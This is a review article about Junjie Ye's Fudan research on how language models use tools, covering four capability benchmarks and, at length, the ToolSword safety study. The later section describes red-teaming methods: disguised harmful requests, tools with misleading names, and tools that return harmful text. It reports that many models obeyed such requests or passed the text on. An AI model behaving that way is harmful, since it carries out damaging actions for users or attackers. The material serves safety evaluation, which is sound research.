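# Junjie Ye: Research at Fudan University on How Language Models Use Tools

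## Ye's career at Fudan and the path to studying tool use

Junjie Ye is a doctoral researcher in natural language processing at Fudan University in Shanghai. Ye studies large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and especially how well they use tools, meaning other software such as search services and file managers. Since January 2024, Ye has been first author of seven papers on this subject. Four test models' ability to use tools, one tests their safety, and two report training experiments. Each paper has between seven and fourteen authors, so the findings and opinions are not Ye's alone.

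Two surveys from the spring of 2026, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* and *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, cite Ye's safety study ToolSword and RoTBench, which tests models on tools with scrambled names and descriptions. The first also cites ToolEyes and the second cites ToolHop, two further tests of ability. Each survey cites well over 150 works, so these citations are modest evidence and show relevance more than influence.

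### One request, from question to answer

An LLM on its own can only produce text. It has no access to today's news and is unreliable at complex calculation. *Survey of Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives these two limitations as the reason for connecting models to tools. In this literature, a tool is an outside program that a model can use by sending it a structured request, known as a tool call. *Tool learning* means getting models to choose tools, call them and use what they return.

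*ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks on which day of the week the English inventor of the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born. Along with the question, the model receives a short document for each available tool. The document for inventor_lookup describes what the tool does and lists its parameters, the values that a caller can supply. The names of the company and the invention are required, and five other parameters, such as a patent number or a range of dates, are optional.

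To write the first call, the model has to pick inventor_lookup over the other tools, recognise which parameters need values, and fill them in with "Richard Hornsby & Sons" and "oil engine". Ordinary code then runs the lookup and adds the result, Herbert Akroyd Stuart, to the model's input. A second call turns the name into a date of birth, 28 January 1864, and a third turns the date into a weekday. The model then tells the user that the answer is Thursday. Because each call depends on the one before it, getting the wrong engineer from the first call can lead to the wrong day even if the later calls run without errors.

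Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TL-Training*, put the loop in one line, which in simplified notation is

$$a_{n+1} = M(q,\ D,\ a_1, \ldots, a_n,\ r_1, \ldots, r_n)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q$ is the user's question and $D$ is the collection of tools. The $a$ terms are the tools the model has called so far, and the $r$ terms are the results. The model uses all of these to choose its next tool, and repeats the process until it can answer. The $r$ terms are unusual because they come from programs that may be outside the control of both the user and the model's developer. *ToolSword*, a safety study by Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), divides the same loop into an input stage (the user's request), an execution stage (choosing and running tools) and an output stage (turning the results into an answer).

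### The dated record, and the trouble with the name

Many computer scientists publish as Junjie Ye, so it is hard to trace one person's career from bibliographies. dblp, a large index of computer science papers, labels its *Junjie Ye* entry as a holding page for papers not yet matched to a particular person. The page lists papers on language models, drone tracking, chip design and antenna engineering.

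The ACL Anthology, the archive of the main computational linguistics conferences, comes much closer with its author page *Junjie Ye*, but two 2022 papers listed there almost certainly belong to someone else. Both are about machine translation with the help of images, and Ye's co-authors on them include Junjun Guo and Zhengtao Yu. None of the co-authors appears elsewhere on the page, and a separate bibliography from the site CSAuthors, also titled *Junjie Ye*, omits both papers. The mix-up is understandable because the Fudan Ye was also working on text paired with images in 2022 and also had a paper at that year's COLING conference.

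Excluding the translation papers, the Anthology page lists 27 papers up to late 2026. Ye is first author of ten, seven of which are the tool papers. The CSAuthors list has 39 entries from 2022 to 2025, but four titles appear both as a preprint and in a conference volume, so it covers 35 works.

The earliest of these papers date from 2022. Ye's Fudan email addresses are the best clue to when Ye studied there, though a small one. The address on a March 2023 paper contains the number 19, while the address used from ToolSword in February 2024 onward contains 23 and has a different Fudan mail domain. If the numbers are years of entry, Ye began an undergraduate degree in 2019 and graduate study in 2023, and was still an undergraduate when the first papers came out. The four-year gap fits the usual length of a Chinese bachelor's degree, but both dates are inferred from the addresses.

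The evidence for Ye's doctoral status is stronger. *Junjie Ye*, a speaker profile on the conference-talk site Underline, describes Ye as a doctoral candidate at Fudan and a student member of the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computing. The profile is undated, but all five talks on it are for papers from 2024 conferences. The most recent affiliation comes from *CCTU*, a test of tool use under complicated rules by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026). It first appeared in March 2026, and the version online that September still listed Fudan as Ye's only affiliation, with the same graduate address. Ye was most likely still working on the doctorate then.

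### The Fudan group and its company partners

Three senior names recur at the end of Ye's author lists: Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang. Huang, in *About Me*, gives her position as professor in Fudan's School of Computer Science and head of the Fudan NLP Lab. ToolSword places Zhang in the same school and Gui in the university's Institute of Modern Languages and Linguistics. The three are on nearly everything. Of the 27 papers in the Anthology, Huang is a co-author of 26, and Gui and Zhang of 25 each. (The Anthology's own tally for Zhang is lower, because it splits the name between two entries.)

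The senior authors also hold most of the corresponding authorships. A corresponding author answers for a paper after publication, and in university laboratories is often the leader of the project or group. Zhang and Gui share the role on ToolSword, Zhang has it alone on TL-Training, Zhang, Gui and Huang share it on ToolHop, and Huang has it on CCTU. None of the papers names Ye's doctoral supervisor, and the corresponding authors vary too much to infer one.

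Ye also has ties to two companies, the closer one being with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ToolHop, from January 2025, lists Ye under both Fudan and ByteDance but doesn't explain Ye's connection to the company. Eight of the other thirteen authors are ByteDance staff with no Fudan affiliation. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the training study known as FTRL, lists Ye as the contact for inquiries and has a footnote to Ye's name that reads "Work done at ByteDance Seed", which is the company's AI research arm. An internship would fit both papers, though neither uses the word.

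The link with Lenovo is looser. TL-Training has three authors from Lenovo Research in Beijing and one from ByteDance Seed, but lists Ye under Fudan alone. The same three Lenovo researchers co-wrote two papers that Ye led on subjects other than tool use. One, from 2025, covers how supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired output) affects a model's existing factual knowledge. In its tests, models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than models fine-tuned on only 240. The other, from 2026, tested 18 models on instructions with several requirements at once, and average accuracy fell from about 81% on the easiest level to 37% on the hardest.

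Company partners matter most when a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, ranks the company's own products. ToolHop avoids this problem because it tests 14 models from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none from ByteDance. The acknowledgements in ToolHop and TL-Training list only public funding, chiefly from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Shanghai city programmes.

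### From sentiment analysis to GPT models to tools

Ye started out in sentiment analysis, the task of judging from a text whether its author likes or dislikes something. In 2022 Ye was first author of a journal article on training models to judge sentiment from words and pictures together. The same year Ye wrote a paper with Siyin Wang and others about implicit sentiment, meaning opinions expressed without obviously positive or negative words. They argued that models did badly at this because they had learned the shortcut of looking for emotional words and ignoring the rest.

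In a third sentiment paper, from October 2023, Ye (again first author) and co-authors made a related criticism of the field's test data. The task was to judge the feeling expressed toward a particular target in a post containing text and an image. They found that existing systems relied mainly on the text, which was enough by itself to determine the answer for most targets. A system could therefore score well on a test of combining text and images while making little use of the images.

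By then Ye had turned to much larger models. In March 2023, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six OpenAI models, from davinci, the original GPT-3 text generator, to gpt-3.5-turbo, the version tuned for chat. It covered nine language-understanding tasks and 21 datasets. The tasks included reading comprehension, finding names in a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models got either instructions alone or instructions with one or three solved examples.

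Newer models were not reliably better. Given only instructions, code-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had released for writing code, came first in reading comprehension and in both sentiment tasks. Text-davinci-003 led in grammatical tagging and in identifying relations between things named in a text. Gpt-3.5-turbo was the best at inference between sentences, but had trouble even following the instructions for grammatical tagging.

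OpenAI improved on text-davinci-002 by adding reinforcement learning from human feedback to create text-davinci-003. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. The two models scored about the same on most tasks, so Ye and colleagues concluded that such training makes answers sound more human without directly improving task performance. This is plausible, but they had to infer it because OpenAI had not documented which tasks it used in the earlier fine-tuning.

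They also used TextFlint, a toolkit from an earlier paper led by Gui, to test robustness, meaning whether a model copes with controlled changes to the test sentences. One change flips the opinion that a product review expresses about a given feature. On laptop reviews, with no solved examples, this lowered the accuracy of the older text-davinci-001 from 85.3% to 53.6%, text-davinci-003 from 83.6% to 47.0%, and gpt-3.5-turbo from 85.7% to 49.8%. Classifying opinions about product features was the only task where the six models differed noticeably in robustness; on the others they were about equally fragile. A companion paper from the same month, with Xuanting Chen as first author and Ye as second, found that GPT models had much the same robustness problems as older models fine-tuned for single tasks.

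The comparison's weak spot is its sample sizes. Ye and the co-authors ran text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo on whole datasets, often thousands of items, but davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 items each. With 100 items, a score of around 93% has a standard error of roughly two and a half points, so narrow wins for code-davinci-002 mean little, though wide ones are still meaningful. All six models are long out of date, and Ye's later work drew more on the way of testing than on the scores.

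None of the papers explains the turn to tools, so the reason can only be inferred from the order in which they appeared. ToolEyes and RoTBench came out in January 2024, about ten months after the GPT study, and ToolSword followed in February. Much as the GPT study had done with sentences, RoTBench changes how tools look on the surface without changing their function, and measures how far the models' performance falls. TL-Training opens by citing both GPT papers of March 2023 for the claim that LLMs are good at understanding language, then turns to what tools would add. Ye, Gui, Zhang and Huang are the only people from the GPT study's author list on any of the first three tool papers, so if a method did pass from one project to the next, they brought it.

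A simpler explanation is that tool use was a popular subject in 2023, and Ye's group, which had a habit of checking how models fail, may have seen that few others were doing so there. ToolSword's introduction cites several papers from that year on teaching models to call outside programs, and nearly all of them are about making models more capable. The group was also working on safety at the time. CodeChameleon, which Ye co-authored, came out in February 2024, the same month as ToolSword, and is about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

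## Tests of how well models use tools

Between January 2024 and March 2026, Ye led work on four benchmarks of tool use. ToolEyes scores the whole process of answering a request, RoTBench disguises the tools, ToolHop makes each call depend on the one before, and CCTU adds rules about how the model may work. The scores from 2024 and 2025 are out of date because companies have since replaced the models, but the reasons the models failed are still informative.

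### ToolEyes and the larger models that did worse

*ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with the easiest way to mark a tool-use test, which is to choose the right tool in advance and check whether the model picks it. First, there is often no single right tool or result, since several search programs can answer the same question and a weather service returns something different every day. Second, picking a tool is only part of the task, because the model also has to understand the request and interpret the result.

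They collected 568 working tools, leaving out any that cost more than 50 cents a call, and sorted them into seven scenarios: text generation, data understanding, real-time search, operating applications, personal life, database lookups and finance. People working in each area then wrote requests, 382 in all. Each model gets a score for five abilities:

- writing output in a format that software can read
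- understanding what the user wants
- planning
- selecting tools
- turning the results into an answer

The overall score is the average of the five. Fixed rules check details such as whether a named tool exists, and GPT-4 grades the rest.

GPT-4 was also one of the ten models tested, and it scored highest, at 70.31%. GPT-3.5-turbo followed with 59.61%, then ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2, a small open model trained specifically to use tools, with 56.30%. Among the general-purpose open models, larger versions often scored lower. Vicuna-1.5 scored 38.76% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 24.27% with 13 billion. Llama 2's chat model rose from 13.59% at 7 billion to 17.98% at 13 billion, then fell to 5.29% at 70 billion.

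The cause was mostly formatting. Developers had trained the Llama models for conversation, and the larger ones more often added a chatty sentence after a tool call, which stopped the software from reading the call. The 70-billion-parameter version failed completely on 91% of the test data for this reason. Vicuna instead inserted stray escape characters, marks that programmers use to flag special symbols, into the names of tools and parameters. The larger Vicuna's calls matched the tool documents less often than the smaller one's (51.86% against 63.49%), but its choices fitted its own stated reasoning slightly better (93.14% against 89.32%). Software that tolerated these formatting errors would probably have shrunk the gap, so the finding is weak evidence that larger models understood tools less well.

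The main weakness of ToolEyes is its use of GPT-4 as the judge. Ye and colleagues compared GPT-4's preferences with those of three human annotators on 200 pairs of attempts and found over 83.5% agreement on every measure. They also found no sign that it favoured itself. But its marking of plans could be odd. In one of their examples, a model looked up Amazon's stock and reported the price, market value and yearly range. GPT-4 gave the plan 3 for validity, partly because the model had not mentioned needing an access key, and 5 for logic. ToolEyes multiplies these two scores, which appear to be out of ten, so an apparently successful answer scored 0.15 out of 1 for planning. GPT-4's own planning score was only 35.70%, which may be partly due to the marking.

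### RoTBench and the cost of correcting a typo

The tools in ToolEyes have clear names, but those in real software are often messier. A tool's name is only a label, since the description explains what the tool does. In *RoTBench*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could cope with bad names. They took 105 requests from ToolEyes, marked the correct call for each by hand, and added increasing amounts of noise, such as typos and swapped names.

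They scored three phases of a call: selecting the tool, identifying the parameters to fill in, and filling them with the right content.

$$S_{\text{tool}} = [t = t'], \qquad S_{\text{param}} = S_{\text{tool}} \times [P = P'], \qquad S_{\text{content}} = S_{\text{param}} \times [c_1 = c_1'] \times \cdots \times [c_N = c_N']$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $P$ is the set of parameters, and $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the contents of the $N$ parameters. A prime marks the correct version, and each square bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because each later phase's score includes the previous one as a factor, choosing the wrong tool gives a score of zero in all three phases.

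The table gives the percentage of correct tool selections for the two GPT models and for three university students, whose scores the researchers averaged.

| Level | Noise | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 75.24 | 80.00 | 88.57 |
| Slight | Extra, missing or wrong characters | 59.05 | 77.14 | 88.57 |
| Medium | Reversed names or random strings | 69.52 | 84.29 | 88.57 |
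| Heavy | Names swapped between tools, or extra required parameters | 56.19 | 60.00 | 85.71 |
| Union | Noise in both tool names and parameters | 53.33 | 58.10 | 85.71 |

GPT-4 chose the right tool for 84 of 105 requests (80.00%) at the Clean level and 61 of 105 (58.10%) at the Union level, a drop too large to be due to chance. The six models fell by about 20 points on average, compared with 3 for the students. By the last phase, GPT-4 got only 40.00% of calls entirely right at the Clean level and 30.48% at the Union level, while the students got 74.29% and 71.43%. The students missed about a quarter of the expected calls even with clean names, so some of the requests or labels were probably unclear.

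Both GPT models did worse when names contained slight typos than when they were random strings. Ye and colleagues traced this to the models' tendency to correct errors. If a tool was labelled "predOict_aTge", a GPT model would choose the right tool but write its name as "predict_age". No tool had that name, so the call failed. Such corrections caused 33.72% of GPT-3.5-turbo's tool-selection errors at the Slight level and 29.17% of GPT-4's. A random string has no obvious typo to correct, so the model copies it.

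RoTBench mainly tests a model's first call, so the model can't see an error message and try again. Ye and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with two completed rounds in its input. Its scores rose by an average of 22.91 points, but they varied more between noise levels than without those rounds. The tests also leave tool descriptions intact, though a badly maintained tool might well have a misleading description too. The paper also proposes a training remedy, RoTTuning.

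### ToolHop and questions that need several calls

Many requests need a chain of tool calls. Developers of earlier datasets usually collected tools and then wrote questions to fit them. When Ye and colleagues introduced ToolHop in January 2025, they argued that this approach doesn't guarantee that one tool's result feeds into the next, or that anyone knows the right final answer.

They worked in the opposite direction, starting with questions from an existing dataset, MoreHopQA, that break down into at least three steps with known answers. For each step, GPT-4o drafted a document describing a suitable tool, then made the tool more elaborate, raising the average number of parameters from 3.49 to 5.91. Finally, it wrote code for the tool, which had to return the known answer for that step. This produced 995 questions and 3,912 tools that run on the tester's own computer. Each question needs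 between three and seven tools, and scoring only requires comparing the model's final answer with the known one.

One question asks for the first letter, in lowercase, of the first name of the father of the director of the film *Little Joe*. GPT-4o first called movie_director_lookup with the film's title, and the tool returned Jessica Hausner. GPT-4o then called family_relationship_finder with her name and the word "father", but got an error message that a required value, data_source, was missing. It tried again with data_source set to "default" and received the name Rudolf Hausner. It correctly answered "r".

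Perhaps the most practical result from the four benchmarks, for people who build tools, is that detailed error messages helped GPT-4o recover from faulty calls. GPT-4o made at least one faulty call on about 94 of the 995 questions. It still answered 47.87% of these correctly when error messages were detailed, but only 24.47% when the researchers cut the message to the single word "Error". In at least one case, it stopped after the shortened message and gave "error" as its final answer.

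GPT-4o scored highest of the 14 models, with 49.04% when instructed to use tools and 23.12% without them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 47.94% with tools and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 45.43%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 25.03%, partly because it made several calls at once on 75.08% of questions, compared with 3.82% for the 72-billion-parameter version. When one call depends on another's result, making them at once forces the model to guess values that earlier calls have not yet returned.

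The ranking depends heavily on how models have to write their tool calls. The 49.04% comes from their built-in format. Ye and colleagues also tried ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each call. Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.76% in the built-in format when tool use was optional, but 57.79% with ReAct, ahead of GPT-4o's 54.17%. The built-in format stopped Llama from writing reasoning and a tool call in the same turn, so its low score was a poor measure of its ability to link calls.

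ToolHop's tools also contain much less data than their descriptions suggest. According to its document, album_release_date_finder uses a comprehensive database covering different versions and regions, but its code contains only one album, U2's *Boy*. In another example, the question was about a colleague of Wernher von Braun, and a biography tool returned no data for von Braun himself, whose year of birth is in any encyclopedia. A model that takes a sensible but unexpected approach can therefore fail to get information that a real service would return.

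### CCTU and the severity of keeping every rule

In ToolHop, a right answer counts however the model reaches it. A business might also care how many paid calls the model made, or whether it got authorisation before opening a record. Ye and colleagues designed CCTU to test such rules, or constraints, together with tool use. They took 200 cases from FTRL, one of Ye's training studies, and had the model Qwen3-32B write constraints into them. Computer science graduate students then revised each case and its checking code until two reviewers in a row found no fault. The 12 kinds of constraint fall into four groups:

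- **Resources:** limits on rounds of interaction, on total tool calls, and on calls to particular tools.
- **Behaviour:** rules about the order of calls, about which calls must go together, and about how many can run at once.
- **Toolset:** using only tools and parameters that exist, filling in every required parameter, and giving values of the right type.
- **Response:** the length, format and content of the final answer.

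Each case has seven kinds of constraint on average. After every step, code checks whether the model has broken a constraint and, if so, returns an explanation and an instruction to revise. The solve rate counts cases in which the model answers every part correctly and corrects any violations. The perfect solve rate counts only those in which it never breaks a constraint.

The table lists the nine models in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it responds. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

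| Model | Perfect solve rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.17 | 24.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.50 | 22.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.83 | 34.17 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.83 | 20.33 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.67 | 24.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.50 | 19.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00 | 18.00 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.17 | 11.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.67 | 21.33 |

GPT-5.2 led on the strict score because it broke fewer constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 broke more but repaired 65.36% of its violations, the highest share of any model, and this put it well ahead on the more lenient score. The better model therefore depends on the job. A repaired violation costs little when the rule is about the length of an answer, but it may come too late when the rule is to get permission before changing a file. (Seed-2.0-Pro is from ByteDance Seed, where Ye had worked on FTRL. It tied for third.)

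Scores below 20% sound dismal, but the strict score is severe by design. As an illustration, suppose a case has seven independent constraints and a model keeps each of them 80% of the time. The chance of keeping all seven is

$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

or about 21%. Even at 90% each, the model would keep all seven less than half the time. Real violations are not independent, since a model that makes too many calls may break two limits at once, so this only shows how quickly small failure rates add up. The model must also answer every part of the question correctly, and the FTRL questions were hard before anyone added constraints.

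Models also do worse with more constraints when no tools are involved. In *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an instruction-following study that Ye wrote with Lenovo researchers, scores fell from 80.82% at the easiest level, which had one type of constraint, to 36.76% at the hardest, which had four. If models had an independent 80.82% chance of satisfying each type, they would satisfy all four about 43% of the time, so compounding could account for most of the fall. CCTU's low scores are thus partly due to a general difficulty with following many instructions at once, not just a difficulty with tools.

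CCTU is also small, with 200 cases, all from one source. GPT-5.2's score of 18.17% amounts to about 36 cases, and its lead over GPT-5.1 is about three. Running each model three times reduces the effect of chance on individual cases, but the test still covers only a small sample of possible tasks.

### How newer models do on similar tests

ToolHop was still in use in January 2026, when *PEARL* used it to test a method for planning chains of tool calls. The best evidence on newer models comes from other benchmarks, whose scores are not directly comparable with ToolHop's or CCTU's.

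*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from IBM, avoids ToolHop's one-album problem. Its more than 8,000 tools draw on real databases in 62 subject areas, and its scoring accepts more than one route to an answer. GPT-5.5 did best, with 70.4% on questions that need one call and 52.4% on those that need a chain of two to five. Every other model's accuracy fell by more than half as the chains grew longer.

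The errors have changed since ToolEyes. On the single-call questions, GPT-5.5 chose the right tool 92.8% of the time, had both the right tool and the right values 81.8% of the time, and gave a fully correct answer 70.4% of the time. Most of its errors therefore came after it had picked the tool, when it had to work out what values to enter and what the results meant.

Models still have serious trouble following rules. Some VAKRA questions come with a policy on which sources the model may use, and sometimes the policy makes the question impossible to answer. GPT-5.5 recognised this on 4.9% of the impossible questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 2.4%, although Naik and colleagues ran the Claude model on only part of the test because of its cost.

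Models can do much better at linked lookups in a tidier setting, such as *AgentHop* (2026), where they answer questions by following citations from one scientific paper to another. GPT-5.3 codex scored 82.5% with tools and 48.6% without. *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests instructions with many constraints, found in November that 421 of its 1,168 tasks were too hard for all 14 models, and that about three in four models failed the average task. The best models have become better at chains of calls since ToolHop came out, but following a long list of rules still seems hard.

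### What these benchmarks cannot show about deployed systems

A benchmark that tests only the model can make a deployed assistant look worse than it is, because the software around the model may fix a misspelled tool name, retry a failed call, or ask a person to approve a payment. RoTBench counts "predict_age" as a failure, for example, but a few lines of code could match it to the nearest real name.

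Artificial tools can also make a model look better than it is. ToolHop's tools have no passwords that expire, no other users changing the same records, and no charge for a mistaken call. Most of its questions are trivia puzzles that no customer would ask, and a wrong answer harms nobody. ToolEyes uses live services, which is closer to real conditions, but it excluded unstable or poorly documented tools, the kinds most likely to cause problems in the workplace.

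Small test sets also can't establish that a serious mistake is rare enough, and better tools would not fix this. If a model got all 200 cases in a benchmark right, its true failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service handling a million requests a day, that would mean up to 15,000 failures. Benchmarks of a few hundred cases can reveal common weaknesses, but to measure rare ones a company needs far larger tests or records of the system in use. Naik and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 75% of teams deploying such systems evaluated them without formal benchmarks of any size.

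## ToolSword and the safety of models that use tools

The benchmarks in the last section score models on doing what the user asked, but when a request is harmful, the right response is to refuse. Companies train models to refuse such requests in conversation. ToolSword, a February 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, tested whether models still refuse when they have tools, and whether they notice when a tool is dangerous or returns bad results. On average, the 11 models failed more than half the time in every part of the study.

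### Six tests in three stages

ToolSword has two tests for each stage of a tool request. At the input stage, the user asks for something harmful, and the model passes if it refuses. For one test, Ye and colleagues took 55 plain requests from an existing collection. These requests cover ten categories, such as fraud, defamation and hacking. The other test has 165 cases that disguise harmful requests to get them past a model's safety training.

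At the execution stage, ToolSword pairs harmless requests with tools that can cause harm. One test swaps tool names, so that the tool called read_file is described as deleting a file. A model that relies on the name could delete the document its user wanted to read. The other test puts a warning in the tool's description. One code generator, for example, comes with a notice that its code always creates or spreads malware, so the model should decline to use it.

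At the output stage, the model has called a tool and must handle the result. In one test, the tool returns harmful text, which the model should not pass on. In the other, the tool returns a wrong answer to a common-sense question or several contradictory answers, and the model should correct the error or point out the conflict.

The researchers marked the responses by hand and compared the models with people. The table gives failure rates as percentages. For the two input tests, the failure rate is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse.

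| Stage | Test | Cases | Tools | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Plain harmful requests | 55 | 15 | 62.64 | 3.64 |
| Input | Disguised harmful requests | 165 | 15 | 61.87 | 3.64 |
| Execution | Swapped tool names | 55 | 18 | 94.54 | 0 |
| Execution | Warnings in tool descriptions | 55 | 15 | 81.82 | 0 |
| Output | Harmful text from tools | 55 | 18 | 90.71 | 0 |
| Output | Errors or contradictions from tools | 55 | 19 | 96.23 | 29.09 |

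That makes 440 cases and 100 tools. The output averages cover only nine models, because the other two could not take in tool results. (The paper's text gives the human rate on plain requests as 3.84%, but its table has 3.64%. The table must be right, since 3.64% is 2 of 55 and no whole number of cases gives 3.84%.)

People did badly only on the last test, and the tools probably weren't the reason, since people also got 29.09% of the questions wrong without them. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered every question correctly on their own but failed all 55 cases when a tool returned bad information. When tool results contradicted each other, models tended to repeat whichever came first.

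### What lies behind the average on harmful requests

GPT-4 carried out 35 of the 55 plain harmful requests, or 63.64%. In another 17 cases it removed the harmful part and carried out the rest, and it refused only 3. Ye and colleagues called the 17 "safe but unintended" and did not count them as failures, although they wrote elsewhere in the paper that any response other than a refusal is unsafe. By that stricter rule, GPT-4 failed 52 of 55, or 94.55%. The lower figure is probably the better measure of harm, since a search without its harmful part may hurt nobody, but the higher one better reflects how rarely GPT-4 refused outright.

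The average of 62.64% also combines two different groups. Five of the 11 models were open models fine-tuned for tool use, including RoTLLaMA from Ye's own group. These five failed on 98.18% of the plain requests. The six general-purpose models averaged 33.03%, and the best of them, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, failed on only 5.45%. The specialised models' results are weak evidence that tools undermine refusals, because ToolSword doesn't show that these models refused harmful requests in conversation to begin with.

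### Whether tools weaken safety training

To test this, Ye and colleagues gave the two GPT models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Failure rates rose when tools were available, most noticeably on the plain requests. On one set of 55 disguised requests, GPT-3.5-turbo failed on 7 without tools and on all 55 with them. They concluded that tools can disrupt a model's safety training.

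However, when the models had tools, they also received an instruction describing them as experts in using tools to handle users' queries, whereas without tools they received only the request. This instruction may itself have made them more willing to comply.

The results on harmful text suggest that tools are not the main cause, at least at the output stage. Ye and colleagues also gave the models the harmful sentences directly and asked for them to be repeated. GPT-4 did so in 48 of 55 cases, compared with all 55 when a tool supplied the text. They attribute this to safety training that concentrates on what users ask for, and much less on text the model is given.

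In October 2026, Gupta, Saha and colleagues ran a closer test in *Behavior Beyond Text*, giving five open models matched versions of 384 harmful requests, some in plain chat and some with tools. They used fixed rules to judge whether a call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data. With tools, the models made unsafe calls for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. This supports ToolSword's conclusion with newer models and far more cases. But the tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording.

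They also examined a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal in chat. With tools present, this pattern weakened in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma 3 27B, which had made few unsafe calls. Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped calling tools, not because it made a safer call. The weakened pattern therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

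### Large models, weak models and apparent safety

Larger models were not reliably safer in ToolSword. On the test with warnings in the descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen used a risky tool in 30 of 55 cases (54.55%) and the 72-billion-parameter version in 48 (87.27%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. On plain harmful requests, the larger model did better, with 3 failures to the smaller model's 12. One possible reason is that the larger model had learned to refuse bad requests but also had a stronger tendency to complete good ones.

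Gupta and colleagues found no clear pattern with size either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, a rate between those of the much smaller Command R and Qwen3. These models come from different companies and were trained differently, so the comparison within the Qwen family is better evidence on the effect of size.

A model can also look safe because it isn't very capable. ChatGLM-3-6B, the smallest model in ToolSword, passed on harmful text in 36 of 55 cases (65.45%), well below the average of 90.71%. The other 19 cases show little sign of caution:

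- In 15, it stopped responding after it received the tool's result.
- In 3, it reported that the tool had run but gave no summary.
- In 1, it recognised the text as dangerous.

The same problem affects later studies. Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A model that calls few tools can also still give harmful answers. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models to use a given web page for a harmful task. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but it often gave a harmful answer without it, so 67.2% of its responses were harmful. Counting only tool calls would have made it look like the safest of their seven open models.

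### Small samples, artificial tools and separate stages

Most of ToolSword's tests have 55 cases, so a single case changes a score by 1.8 points. GPT-4's score of 63.64% on plain requests is compatible with a true rate between about 50% and 75%. The gaps between models and people are much too large for this uncertainty to matter, but the order of models with similar scores is unreliable. Conclusions about particular kinds of harm are also unreliable, since only one of the 55 plain requests was about theft. In the paper's appendix, Ye and colleagues defend their choice of cases by noting that they took the harmful requests from datasets widely used in safety research, and adapted the tools from the ToolEyes library to cover its seven scenarios. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about variety, but the samples are still small.

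The tools are also artificial, which makes one execution test easier than real life and the other probably harder. A real malicious tool is unlikely to carry a warning that it produces malware, so failing the test with warnings is more worrying. In the test with swapped names, a tool that deletes files might be called read_file, which few developers would do except by mistake or sabotage. GPT-4 chose the wrong tool in all 55 of these cases, but it chose the right one more than half the time at the RoTBench level that includes swapped names. ToolSword often swaps the names of tools with opposite effects, such as reading and deleting, which may make the misleading name harder to ignore.

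Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they test each stage separately, but reply that the three stages together cover the whole process and give a more detailed picture. That is true, but separate tests don't show how the stages affect one another. For instance, a model that refuses a harmful request never reaches the dangerous tool, while one that accepts a false result may then make a damaging call. This gap has grown as research has moved from single calls to long chains, a shift that *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* describes.

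Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a related criticism in *SafeToolBench*. They compared nine earlier safety benchmarks and credited only ToolSword with examining risks in both the user's instructions and the tools, but faulted it for not considering the two together. In their example, a user asks an assistant to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Both actions are ordinary, but together they expose private information. Their benchmark tests whether models can spot the danger in 1,200 risky instructions before any tool runs.

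Xia and colleagues also classed ToolSword among the benchmarks that don't assess risk before tools run. This is true of the output tests, which begin after a tool has returned something, but the input and execution tests score the model's decision to make a call, whatever happens next.

### The authors' remedies and later attempts at a defence

ToolSword offers no defence against the problems it found. Ye and colleagues listed this as a limitation and wrote that addressing it would be a priority, but none of the tool papers that Ye has led since then presents one. They did suggest a direction for each stage:

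- **Input:** use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or similar methods, to align models with tool documentation.
- **Execution:** develop training algorithms that help models understand what the documentation tells them about a tool.
- **Output:** have several models work together to catch and correct mistakes.

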